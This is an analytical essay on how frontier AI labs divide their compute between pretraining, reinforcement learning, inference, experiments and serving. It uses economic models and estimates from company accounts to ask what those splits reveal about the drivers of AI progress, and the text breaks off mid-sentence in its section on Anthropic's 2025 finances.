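# What the division of AI labs' compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference shows about the drivers of progress

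## Where a frontier lab's computing power goes

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies depend on computing power, or compute, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

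A lab has to divide this capacity, because a chip that is answering a customer's question cannot also be training the next model or testing ideas for a later one. Labs disclose little about how they divide it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as something the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of the company's own. Forecasters study the figures that become public because the people who allocate the chips can see results that outsiders cannot.

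### One model, from experiments to customers

Work on a model begins well before the final training run, which is the run that produces it. Researchers train small models to find out which changes to the data, architecture or training method are worth keeping, then try the promising ones at larger sizes. Existing models generate synthetic data, meaning text or solved problems for the new model to learn from. Some of the models trained along the way are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count all of this, together with the final training run, as research compute.

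The final run begins with pretraining. The model processes a very large body of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The chips make a forward pass, which computes these probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the true next token would have received a higher probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.2 gives 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*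 (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The work done on it after pretraining is called post-training. Developers show the model worked examples, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which now usually takes the largest part of the post-training compute. In RL, the model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug in a program. Each attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the attempt, and the chips then adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among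 the things that Anthropic's models learn at this stage, and notes that the stage has no effect on pretraining loss.

Generating rollouts takes up much of the chips' time in RL, and rollouts have become long. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces Microsoft AI's timings for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median was 2 minutes for following instructions, 34 minutes for competitive programming and 93 minutes for software engineering, where a rollout ran to 249 turns. Other models use compute too. A language model often grades answers that no program can check, and OpenAI has put the overhead of monitoring its models' written reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute that it monitors.

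Pretraining and RL also differ in how much a model can learn from each token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates this in bits of information. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts well. An RL task that ends in plain success or failure provides at most one bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens or more to get it. Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model learns, and that one bit about whether it solved the task can be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum comment.

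In the last stage, serving, the model's parameters stay fixed and the chips run only forward passes, one after another, to produce the text a customer reads. Running a trained model is called inference, and serving is one use of it. Labs also use inference to generate synthetic data and produce rollouts, so a large part of their inference may never reach a customer. The compute used per answer also varies, because a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes using more compute per answer in this way as widespread among developers.

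### Three ways to count the same work

The most direct way to measure compute is to count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that neural networks perform. Frontier training runs take somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

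GPU-time is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. (GPUs are the commonest kind of AI chip.) It differs from FLOP because no chip works at its peak speed for long. Data has to arrive from memory and from other chips, and the arithmetic units wait. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Multiply GPU-time by a rental price and the result is dollars. Denain and Wu write the whole conversion as one formula:

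$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the FLOP that one chip performs in an hour gives the GPU-hours the run needs. The estimate uses the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a price between $1.50 and $3 an hour. At 25% utilisation, a pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 11.2 million GPU-hours. That would take 10,000 chips 47 days and cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

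Suppose the developer follows pretraining with an RL run of the same size in FLOP, at 10% utilisation. That run needs 28 million GPU-hours and costs $56 million, so RL makes up half of the model's training in FLOP but 71% in GPU-time or dollars. If the two stages had equal GPU-time instead, RL would account for only 29% of the FLOP. A claim that RL "equals" pretraining therefore means little unless it specifies the unit. Utilisation is lower in RL because a model writes a rollout one token at a time, while in pretraining the chips can process all the positions of a text at once. The size of this difference in practice is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining; for RL they give 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix.

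Outsiders often have evidence for only one of the three counts. Epoch AI, the research group that also published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. It knew more about the data centre than about the FLOP, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a cost of $130 million and the high ones nearly $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, since all three guesses would have to err in the same direction to reach either end, but the spread is typical of estimates in this field.

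### Three splits that are easy to confuse

"How a lab divides its compute" can refer to three different divisions, each with its own total.

One way to divide all of a lab's compute is between developing models and running them for customers. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

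Labs also divide their research compute between final training runs and everything else. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

RL compute can also be compared with pretraining compute within a single model. The RL share is then RL compute as a fraction of that model's total training compute.

RL's share of a model's final training can differ widely from its share of a lab's total compute. Suppose a lab spends $100 on compute, $30 on serving and $70 on research. A tenth of the research money, $7, pays for final training runs, and half of that goes to RL. The lab could truthfully announce that RL makes up 50% of its newest model's training, but that RL training would account for only $3.50 of the $100. The other $63 of research money could go mostly to RL experiments or mostly to pretraining experiments without changing the 50% figure.

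Compute figures for a single model are easily confused with those for a whole company. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That comparison covers only the final training runs. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected research compute rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop. A chart in Lambert's talk gives estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, made by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Between early 2024 and late 2026, post-training rises from 5% to 55% of their compute and pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. These are shares of the two companies' entire capacity, so they don't show that a typical model now receives eight times as much RL as pretraining.

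Some work is hard to classify even when the totals are kept separate. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Recent post-training methods raise a similar problem. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with its own RL, and then trains a single final model to learn from all of them. The specialists' RL could be counted as part of the final run or as experiments, and the choice would considerably change the model's RL share.

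### Drivers of progress, and how they have changed

Forecasters want to know how labs divide their compute so that they can identify the driver of progress, meaning the input whose growth accounts for most of the improvement in capabilities over a given period. The candidates include pretraining compute, RL compute and the inference compute spent on each answer, as well as inputs that no compute split records, such as better algorithms and better data. The definition specifies a period because an input can drive progress for five years and then stop, and a forecast that extends its trend line will miss whatever replaces it.

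Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. A forecast based on pretraining loss would therefore have put o3 at about GPT-4o's level. Lorica credits much of the gain to RL.

Until about 2023, forecasters could do well by following a single trend, the growth in pretraining. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Ord attributes much of the progress to doing more or less the same thing at ever larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training.

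In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contained two charts that forecasters have reproduced ever since. Both plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. One chart shows the compute used for RL training, and the other shows the compute the model uses at inference, while it thinks about a problem. Accuracy rises steadily with compute in both charts.

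OpenAI could therefore improve results by scaling either RL or inference, without a larger pretraining run. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 exams and o1 solved 74%. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most frequent answer, the figure rose to 83%, purely from additional inference. The post did not give the FLOP on either axis, so readers could see that more RL helped but could not work out how much RL o1 had received relative to its pretraining.

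RL probably used little compute in OpenAI's first reasoning models. For o1 and its immediate successors, Epoch AI assumed that RL took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying model. Yet according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same pretrained base, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets the company's later loss data in much the same way. If they are right, a minor part of training compute was driving OpenAI's progress, and anyone judging by share of compute would have wrongly credited pretraining.

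A small item can have this effect because it is cheap to multiply. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

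The evidence still does not justify crediting RL alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and that reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times steeper. But heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the trend lines do not show how much each contributed. The three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL is easiest to apply.

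The balance has kept shifting since then. Later reports described models whose RL used as much compute as their pretraining. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster than before.

A change in one of these splits is thus hard for an outsider to interpret. Suppose a lab doubles its RL share. Its researchers may have found that RL now brings larger gains than pretraining. They may equally have had a release date to meet and no time for a new pretraining run, which is part of Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5. Or the rollouts may have become longer and more compute-intensive. The outsider needs further evidence to rule out any of these explanations.

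## Theory: when a division of compute reveals what drives progress

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. Forecasters apply the same reasoning to AI labs. Suppose a lab's researchers expect one more dollar of RL to improve their next model more than one more dollar of pretraining. They should shift spending from pretraining to RL. As they do, the gain from each extra dollar of RL will usually shrink and the loss from each dollar taken from pretraining will usually grow. They should stop when one more dollar would improve the model equally in either use. If the lab follows this rule, its split is evidence about returns that it never published.

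*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives this stopping rule in a simplified mathematical model, where a developer divides a fixed budget between training examples and repeated attempts at each problem after training. The developer should add training until its marginal gain (the gain from the last unit of budget) falls to that of further attempts. The paper also covers the case where training makes each extra attempt more productive. The developer should then train more than this simple comparison suggests, because some of the benefit of training appears only at inference.

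When a lab can gain nothing more by moving money between pretraining and RL, the last dollar spent on each is worth the same, whatever the split. So a 90–10 split does not mean that pretraining is nine times as useful. To infer the returns from the split, an outsider has to assume a formula for how the two inputs combine, and the answer depends heavily on the formula chosen.

### Reading returns from shares

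The simplest candidate is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe how capital and labour produce output. With invented exponents, it might be:

$$\text{capability} = P^{0.3} \times R^{0.1}$$

Here P and R are a lab's spending on pretraining compute and RL compute. Doubling P raises capability by 23%, and doubling R raises it by 7%. One more dollar of pretraining raises capability by a fraction 0.3/P, and one more dollar of RL raises it by a fraction 0.1/R. These gains are equal when P is three times R, so the best split is 75% pretraining and 25% RL for any budget. Each input's best share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. An outsider who trusts the formula can therefore infer from a 75–25 split that pretraining has three times the exponent of RL.

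Researchers sometimes infer how much an input contributes to progress from its share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 as the exponent for cognitive labour in research because labour accounts for around 70% of research and development spending in US National Science Foundation data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument about the split between training and serving on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He assumes that returns to training are logarithmic, so each doubling of compute brings the same improvement. A lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute and raises training's share from 50% to 70% makes its training only 1.4 times larger. Amodei thinks the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He concludes that training's share should be somewhere in the middle, "not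 5%, not 95%".

Even if the Cobb–Douglas formula is exactly right, shares give only the ratio of the exponents. Exponents of 0.03 and 0.01 would also produce a 75–25 split, but a tenfold increase in both inputs would then raise capability by less than 10%, compared with 151% under the original exponents. Nearly all progress would then have to come from something other than compute.

Small errors in allocation also do little harm, which makes the ratio of the exponents hard to infer from a lab's split. With the original exponents, a lab that gave RL 15% of its compute would do as well as one that divided its compute perfectly but had about 3% less of it. A lab that gave RL 40% would lose the equivalent of about 5% of its compute. Few labs could detect losses of that size, or would delay a release to avoid them. Yet an outsider would infer from the first split that pretraining's exponent was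 5.7 times RL's, and from the second that it was 1.5 times RL's.

The 75–25 rule applies to dollars or chip-time, because those are what a lab rations. At the utilisation rates used earlier, 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, the same split gives RL only 12% of the FLOP, so treating FLOP shares as exponents would underestimate RL's exponent by about half.

### How better RL can end up with a smaller share

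Under Cobb–Douglas, a lab would never change its split because RL had become more efficient. This is a peculiarity of the formula, and a more general function removes it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the function for research compute and research labour, but it can describe pretraining and RL equally well:

$$\text{capability} = \left[a\,(E_P P)^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (1-a)\,(E_R R)^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

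E_P and E_R are the efficiency of each kind of training, meaning the useful work it does per dollar, and a is a fixed weight. The important number is s, the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the lab can largely replace one with the other. If s is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. Cobb–Douglas is the case where s equals 1.

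Suppose researchers make RL four times as efficient. A unit of useful RL now costs a quarter of what it did, so the lab raises its ratio of useful RL to useful pretraining by a factor of 4^s. Each unit of useful RL also needs only a quarter of the compute. The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute therefore changes by 4^s divided by 4, or 4^(s−1). For a lab with a budget of $100 that started with a 75–25 split, the results are:

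| Elasticity of substitution | Change in ratio of RL to pretraining compute | New RL share | Useful RL (25 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves | 14% | 57 |
| 1 | none | 25% | 100 |
| 2 | quadruples | 57% | 229 |

The first row would apply if RL could only strengthen abilities that pretraining had already put within the model's reach. More efficient RL would soon leave few such abilities to strengthen, so the lab would move the freed compute to pretraining. RL's share would fall from 25% to 14%, but because RL now achieved four times as much per unit of compute, the lab would still get more than twice as much useful RL as before. An outsider who saw only the fall in RL's share might think the lab now considered RL less useful. The last row would apply if RL and pretraining were alternative ways to teach the same skills, so that the lab used whichever needed less compute.

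A rising RL share is just as ambiguous. If RL and pretraining are substitutes, it suggests that RL has become relatively more efficient. If they are complements, it suggests that RL has become relatively less efficient, perhaps because pretraining methods have improved faster or because longer rollouts require more compute, and the lab has to devote more compute to RL to keep the two in balance.

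*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) contains a worked example of this for data and compute. The paper fits a formula for a model's error to small training runs, totalling 206 GPU-hours, and uses it to find the cheapest mix of model size, data and training. When data costs as little as web text, the developer should spend 12% of the budget on it. When the price of data relative to compute is 1,000 times higher, as it might be for labels written by experts, the best share rises to 86%, even though the data is just as useful as before. The developer would then buy about a hundredth as much data and train on it about 1,250 times instead of three.

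### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure s for research compute and research labour from the labs' choices. If labs minimise costs, the logarithm of compute per researcher should rise linearly with the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute, with slope s. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using headcounts, wages and GPU rental prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the labs used far more of it per researcher. They estimated s at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

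In another version, the input is the number of experiments that a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each FLOP became cheaper. The estimate in this version was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that additional researchers were useless without additional experiments.

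Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across several checks, but calculating compute prices differently lowered their first estimate from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. Their data on research compute are also very thin. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant. They might not if it changed over time, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". That estimate is supposed to measure the effect of having more or fewer large experiments, but the fixed ratio keeps their number constant.

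Other work on this elasticity relies on analogy, judgement or assumption. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and offered 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing, as a guide. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, which suggests that labour and compute are complements. They also thought that abundant AI labour could extract much more from each experiment, through better designs and smaller tests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out and treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes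 that research tasks are complements and leaves the allocation of compute among its roles to future research.

None of these figures is an estimate for pretraining and RL, so a forecaster cannot tell which row of the table applies. Some researchers have avoided this problem by training models under different splits and measuring which RL share works best.

### Shares and growth

What makes an input a driver of progress is its growth, so its present share is only part of what a forecaster needs. Taking logarithms of the Cobb–Douglas formula shows what else is involved:

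$$\text{growth in } \ln(\text{capability}) = 0.3 \times \text{growth in } \ln P + 0.1 \times \text{growth in } \ln R$$

Each input contributes its exponent multiplied by the increase in its logarithm. If pretraining compute doubles in a year while RL compute rises tenfold, pretraining contributes 0.21 and RL 0.23. RL is then the larger source of progress that year, although its exponent is a third of pretraining's.

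RL can grow this fast only if it starts small. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on RL. For the next model, it leaves pretraining unchanged and raises RL to $100 million. RL compute grows a hundredfold, but total spending slightly less than doubles, from $101 million to $200 million. Capability rises by 58%, all of it due to RL. If the lab had put the extra $99 million into pretraining instead, capability would have risen by 23%.

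The lab gains so much because its original split was bad. When it spent $1 million on RL, the last dollar of RL added 33 times as much capability as the last dollar of pretraining. Applying the revealed-preference argument to that split would have led to the conclusion that RL's exponent was a hundredth of pretraining's, when it was a third. With these exponents, the lab then spent too much on RL. Spending $150 million on pretraining and $50 million on RL would have raised capability by 67% for the same money. A well-informed lab would spend equal amounts on the two only if the exponents were equal or a formula other than Cobb–Douglas applied.

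A second hundredfold increase in RL compute would take much longer than the first. RL already takes half the budget, so even a lab that gave up pretraining could only double it. Beyond that, RL compute can grow no faster than the budget. If the budget grows fourfold a year, roughly as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising, the first hundredfold increase requires about six months of budget growth. The second requires about three years and four months if the split stays the same. For this reason, several forecasters predicted that the catch-up of RL would be a one-time gain.

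Once both inputs grow at the same rate, RL supplies a quarter of the growth due to compute, which is also its optimal share of compute under Cobb–Douglas. A lab's split of compute is therefore a reasonable guide to the sources of progress if the lab chose it well and it has been stable for some time. Forecasters most want a guide while one input is catching up, but the split is a poor one then.

This accounting also assumes that each input's contribution can be separated from the others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this may fail for algorithms and compute because some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old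 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. The remaining factor of 1.3 requires both the new algorithms and the larger run, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit for it. The contributions of pretraining and RL could be hard to separate for the same reason if RL works better on a stronger base model.

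### Why training and inference might cost about the same

Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, is the best-known attempt to predict from theory how a lab splits its compute between the two. It starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute to process in training as in inference, because of the backward pass. OpenAI therefore seemed to be using similar amounts of compute for both, when either could easily have been many times larger.

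Erdil's explanation is that a developer can often get the same performance by training more and using less compute per answer, or the reverse. For example, it can train a smaller model on more data, so that each answer takes less compute. Or it can have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt, to make up for less training. Erdil took estimates of these trade-offs from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), who found as a rule of thumb that each technique cuts one kind of compute by about a factor of 10 and raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10, though Erdil treated the two factors as equal.

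Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and can increase training tenfold and cut inference tenfold without its customers noticing any difference in quality. This exchange reduces its total compute from 101 zettaFLOP to 20, with 10 for training and 10 for inference. Any further exchange would raise the total, so an equal split uses the least compute.

The exchange rate need not be one for one. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that multiplying training by 10^β allows the lab to divide inference by 10^α. A small exchange raises the cost of training in proportion to βT and lowers the cost of inference in proportion to αI. At the cheapest point these are equal, which gives:

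$$\text{training share} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} \qquad\qquad \text{inference share} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

This is the Cobb–Douglas rule again, with α as the exponent on training and β as the exponent on inference. If ten times more training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100, training should get two-thirds of the total. Erdil checks this with a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. If the lab starts with 150 for each, it can multiply training by 10^0.1, divide inference by 10^0.2, and get the same performance for a total of about 283. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same change would raise the total to about 315.

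Training and inference compute would differ tenfold only if α were more than ten times β or less than a tenth of it, and the estimates from Villalobos and Atkinson are far from either. Training on more data than usual can reduce inference compute by up to a factor of 10^0.7 while increasing training compute by a factor of 10^1.2, which implies a training share of 37%. When a program can check answers with little compute, repeated attempts can reduce training compute by a factor of 10^3 while increasing inference compute by a factor of 10^6, which implies a training share of 67%.

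Erdil thought that if he was wrong, the most likely reason was that these trade-offs would run out. A lab might apply every known method of saving inference and still find that inference dominated its costs. Epoch AI later wrote that the trade-offs are often useful over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that. Reasoning models also complicate the argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Toby Ord, agrees with him that RL helps largely by enabling models to make productive use of longer outputs. More RL may therefore increase the amount of inference that customers want, whereas in Erdil's argument extra training replaces inference.

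Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 show how loose the prediction is. By Downing's estimate, serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill, so research and training took more than twice as much as serving. But most research compute goes on experiments, which Erdil's trade-off does not cover. If Anthropic's final training runs took 10% of its research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, serving would have cost up to about five times as much as those runs. Both ratios are within a factor of ten, although serving is the smaller amount in the first and the larger in the second.

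### How well labs meet the assumptions

A lab can equalise the returns to different uses of compute only if it knows what they are. OpenAI probably did not know the returns to RL in 2025. Epoch AI expected the company to go back to larger training runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. Epoch AI's reply to Ord also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it developed o1 and o3, because RL was still a small part of the cost of training. Better methods have since changed the returns. In one much smaller experiment cited in the reply, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same proportional increase in compute. So exponents that an outsider inferred from OpenAI's 2024 split could easily have been wrong a year later.

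Labs also use compute for experiments to find out what the returns are. An RL experiment can be worth running even if the researchers expect it to fail, because a success would change how they train every later model. If much of a lab's experimental compute goes to RL, its researchers may be confident in RL or may be unsure about it. RL's share could fall once they have answered their main questions, even if RL works well.

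Labs can move compute between uses fairly freely, but they are less free to change the total. Anthropic has committed $417 billion to compute contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to 20 years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company has also worked for years on software that assigns work to different kinds of chips from different suppliers, so a long contract need not tie a chip to one task. At OpenAI, managers reassessed the internal compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured at the time to Superalignment, a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the team received far less. The share of compute that a lab announces is therefore weaker evidence of its priorities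 than the share it actually uses.

Customer demand can change the split of compute faster than any research finding can. When OpenAI's image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, the company moved a large amount of compute from research to serving, for reasons unrelated to the returns on research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this "sacrificing the future for the present" in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

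Amodei thinks this is how the industry normally works. A lab buys compute in advance and has a target for dividing it between training and inference, but the actual division "gets determined by demand". In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training. If fewer customers come than the lab expected, it has more than half its compute left for research, trains stronger models and may lose money. If more come, it has less left for research. An outsider who sees research's share rise could therefore mistake disappointing sales for a growing belief in research.

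Competition also affects the split. Amodei expects a small number of companies to compete by raising their research budgets, since a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. One lab may then raise its research share because another has done so, even if its own researchers expect no more from an extra dollar than they did before.

Revenue from inference can also pay for later training, which a single year's division of compute does not show. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of compute. In his illustration, a lab spends $10 on capacity for inference, takes in $50, and can put all the profit into training. A lab that wanted to train as much as possible over several years might therefore begin by using more of its chips to serve customers.

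## Company accounts: research, final training runs and serving

Most estimates of how a whole company divides its compute start from its financial accounts. Some companies have filed these with regulators, while others gave investors figures that journalists later saw. Accounts record payments rather than what the chips did, so an analyst has to make several assumptions to estimate how compute was divided between research, final training runs and serving.

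### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on documents that investors received in September 2024, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The documents put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research cost, spreading it over several years and counting only part of it in 2024. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate what OpenAI actually spent that year. It did not know how OpenAI distinguished training from research, so it added the two together, which gave $5 billion for research compute, including all training, and about $2 billion for serving.

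To estimate how much research compute went to final training runs, Epoch AI looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The window starts late because a model comes out some time after the company pays for its training. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the days they ran and the rental price, using the ranges given earlier. For the other models, it guessed a range of FLOP and converted that into dollars. The range for GPT-4o was 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the range for the video generator Sora Turbo was much wider, from 10^24 to 10^26. The final runs came to roughly $500 million in total, or 9.6% of research compute.

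GPT-4.5 makes up most of that sum. The geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges are about 63,000 chips running for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour, or around $390 million. The same approach gives perhaps $30 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, a month before the window closed. If it had waited until April, the same method would have put final runs at roughly 2% of research compute, even though OpenAI would have used its chips the same way in 2024.

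The other assumptions matter less. If OpenAI amortised research compute over three years instead of two, it spent $6 billion on research compute, and final runs took 8% of that. The $3 billion for training may also include expenses other than compute. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes The Information as reporting that it also covered expenses such as paying for data. Every $500 million of such expenses would raise the share of final runs by about one percentage point.

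Epoch AI warns that the documents are not completely reliable, partly because they include projections for the last quarter of 2024. Their totals fit what else was known about OpenAI's finances. The company took in about $3.7 billion that year and lost heavily, so its costs must have been well above $4 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would be about half of its revenue, which is plausible. That figure presumably excludes the inference that Microsoft ran for its own products, such as Copilot, under a licence to use OpenAI's models.

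### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu used these to check whether the low share of compute that OpenAI spent on final training runs was unusual. MiniMax reported $141 million of research compute for the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million for the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each figure with the estimated cost of the models the company released over a 12-month period starting one quarter later.

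They calculated these costs from FLOP, using the formula given earlier. Because they didn't know each company's utilisation or the price it paid, they ran 50,000 simulations that varied both, along with the FLOP of models whose developers had published too little information. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of research compute for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

The figure for MiniMax depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share of final runs to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the research that produced them. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, the full-year total must be higher than $141 million and the share of final runs lower than 22.6%.

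Z.ai's share is probably too high for a different reason. Its accounts show what it paid other companies for research compute, but its spending on its own research hardware is not listed separately.

Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs. If experiments reached half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP. Even so, final runs would remain a minority at all three companies.

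### Anthropic in 2025

For Anthropic, Epoch AI used figures that The Information published in December 2025. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, had spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and had a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of delivering the product. Those costs therefore took the other 60% of revenue:

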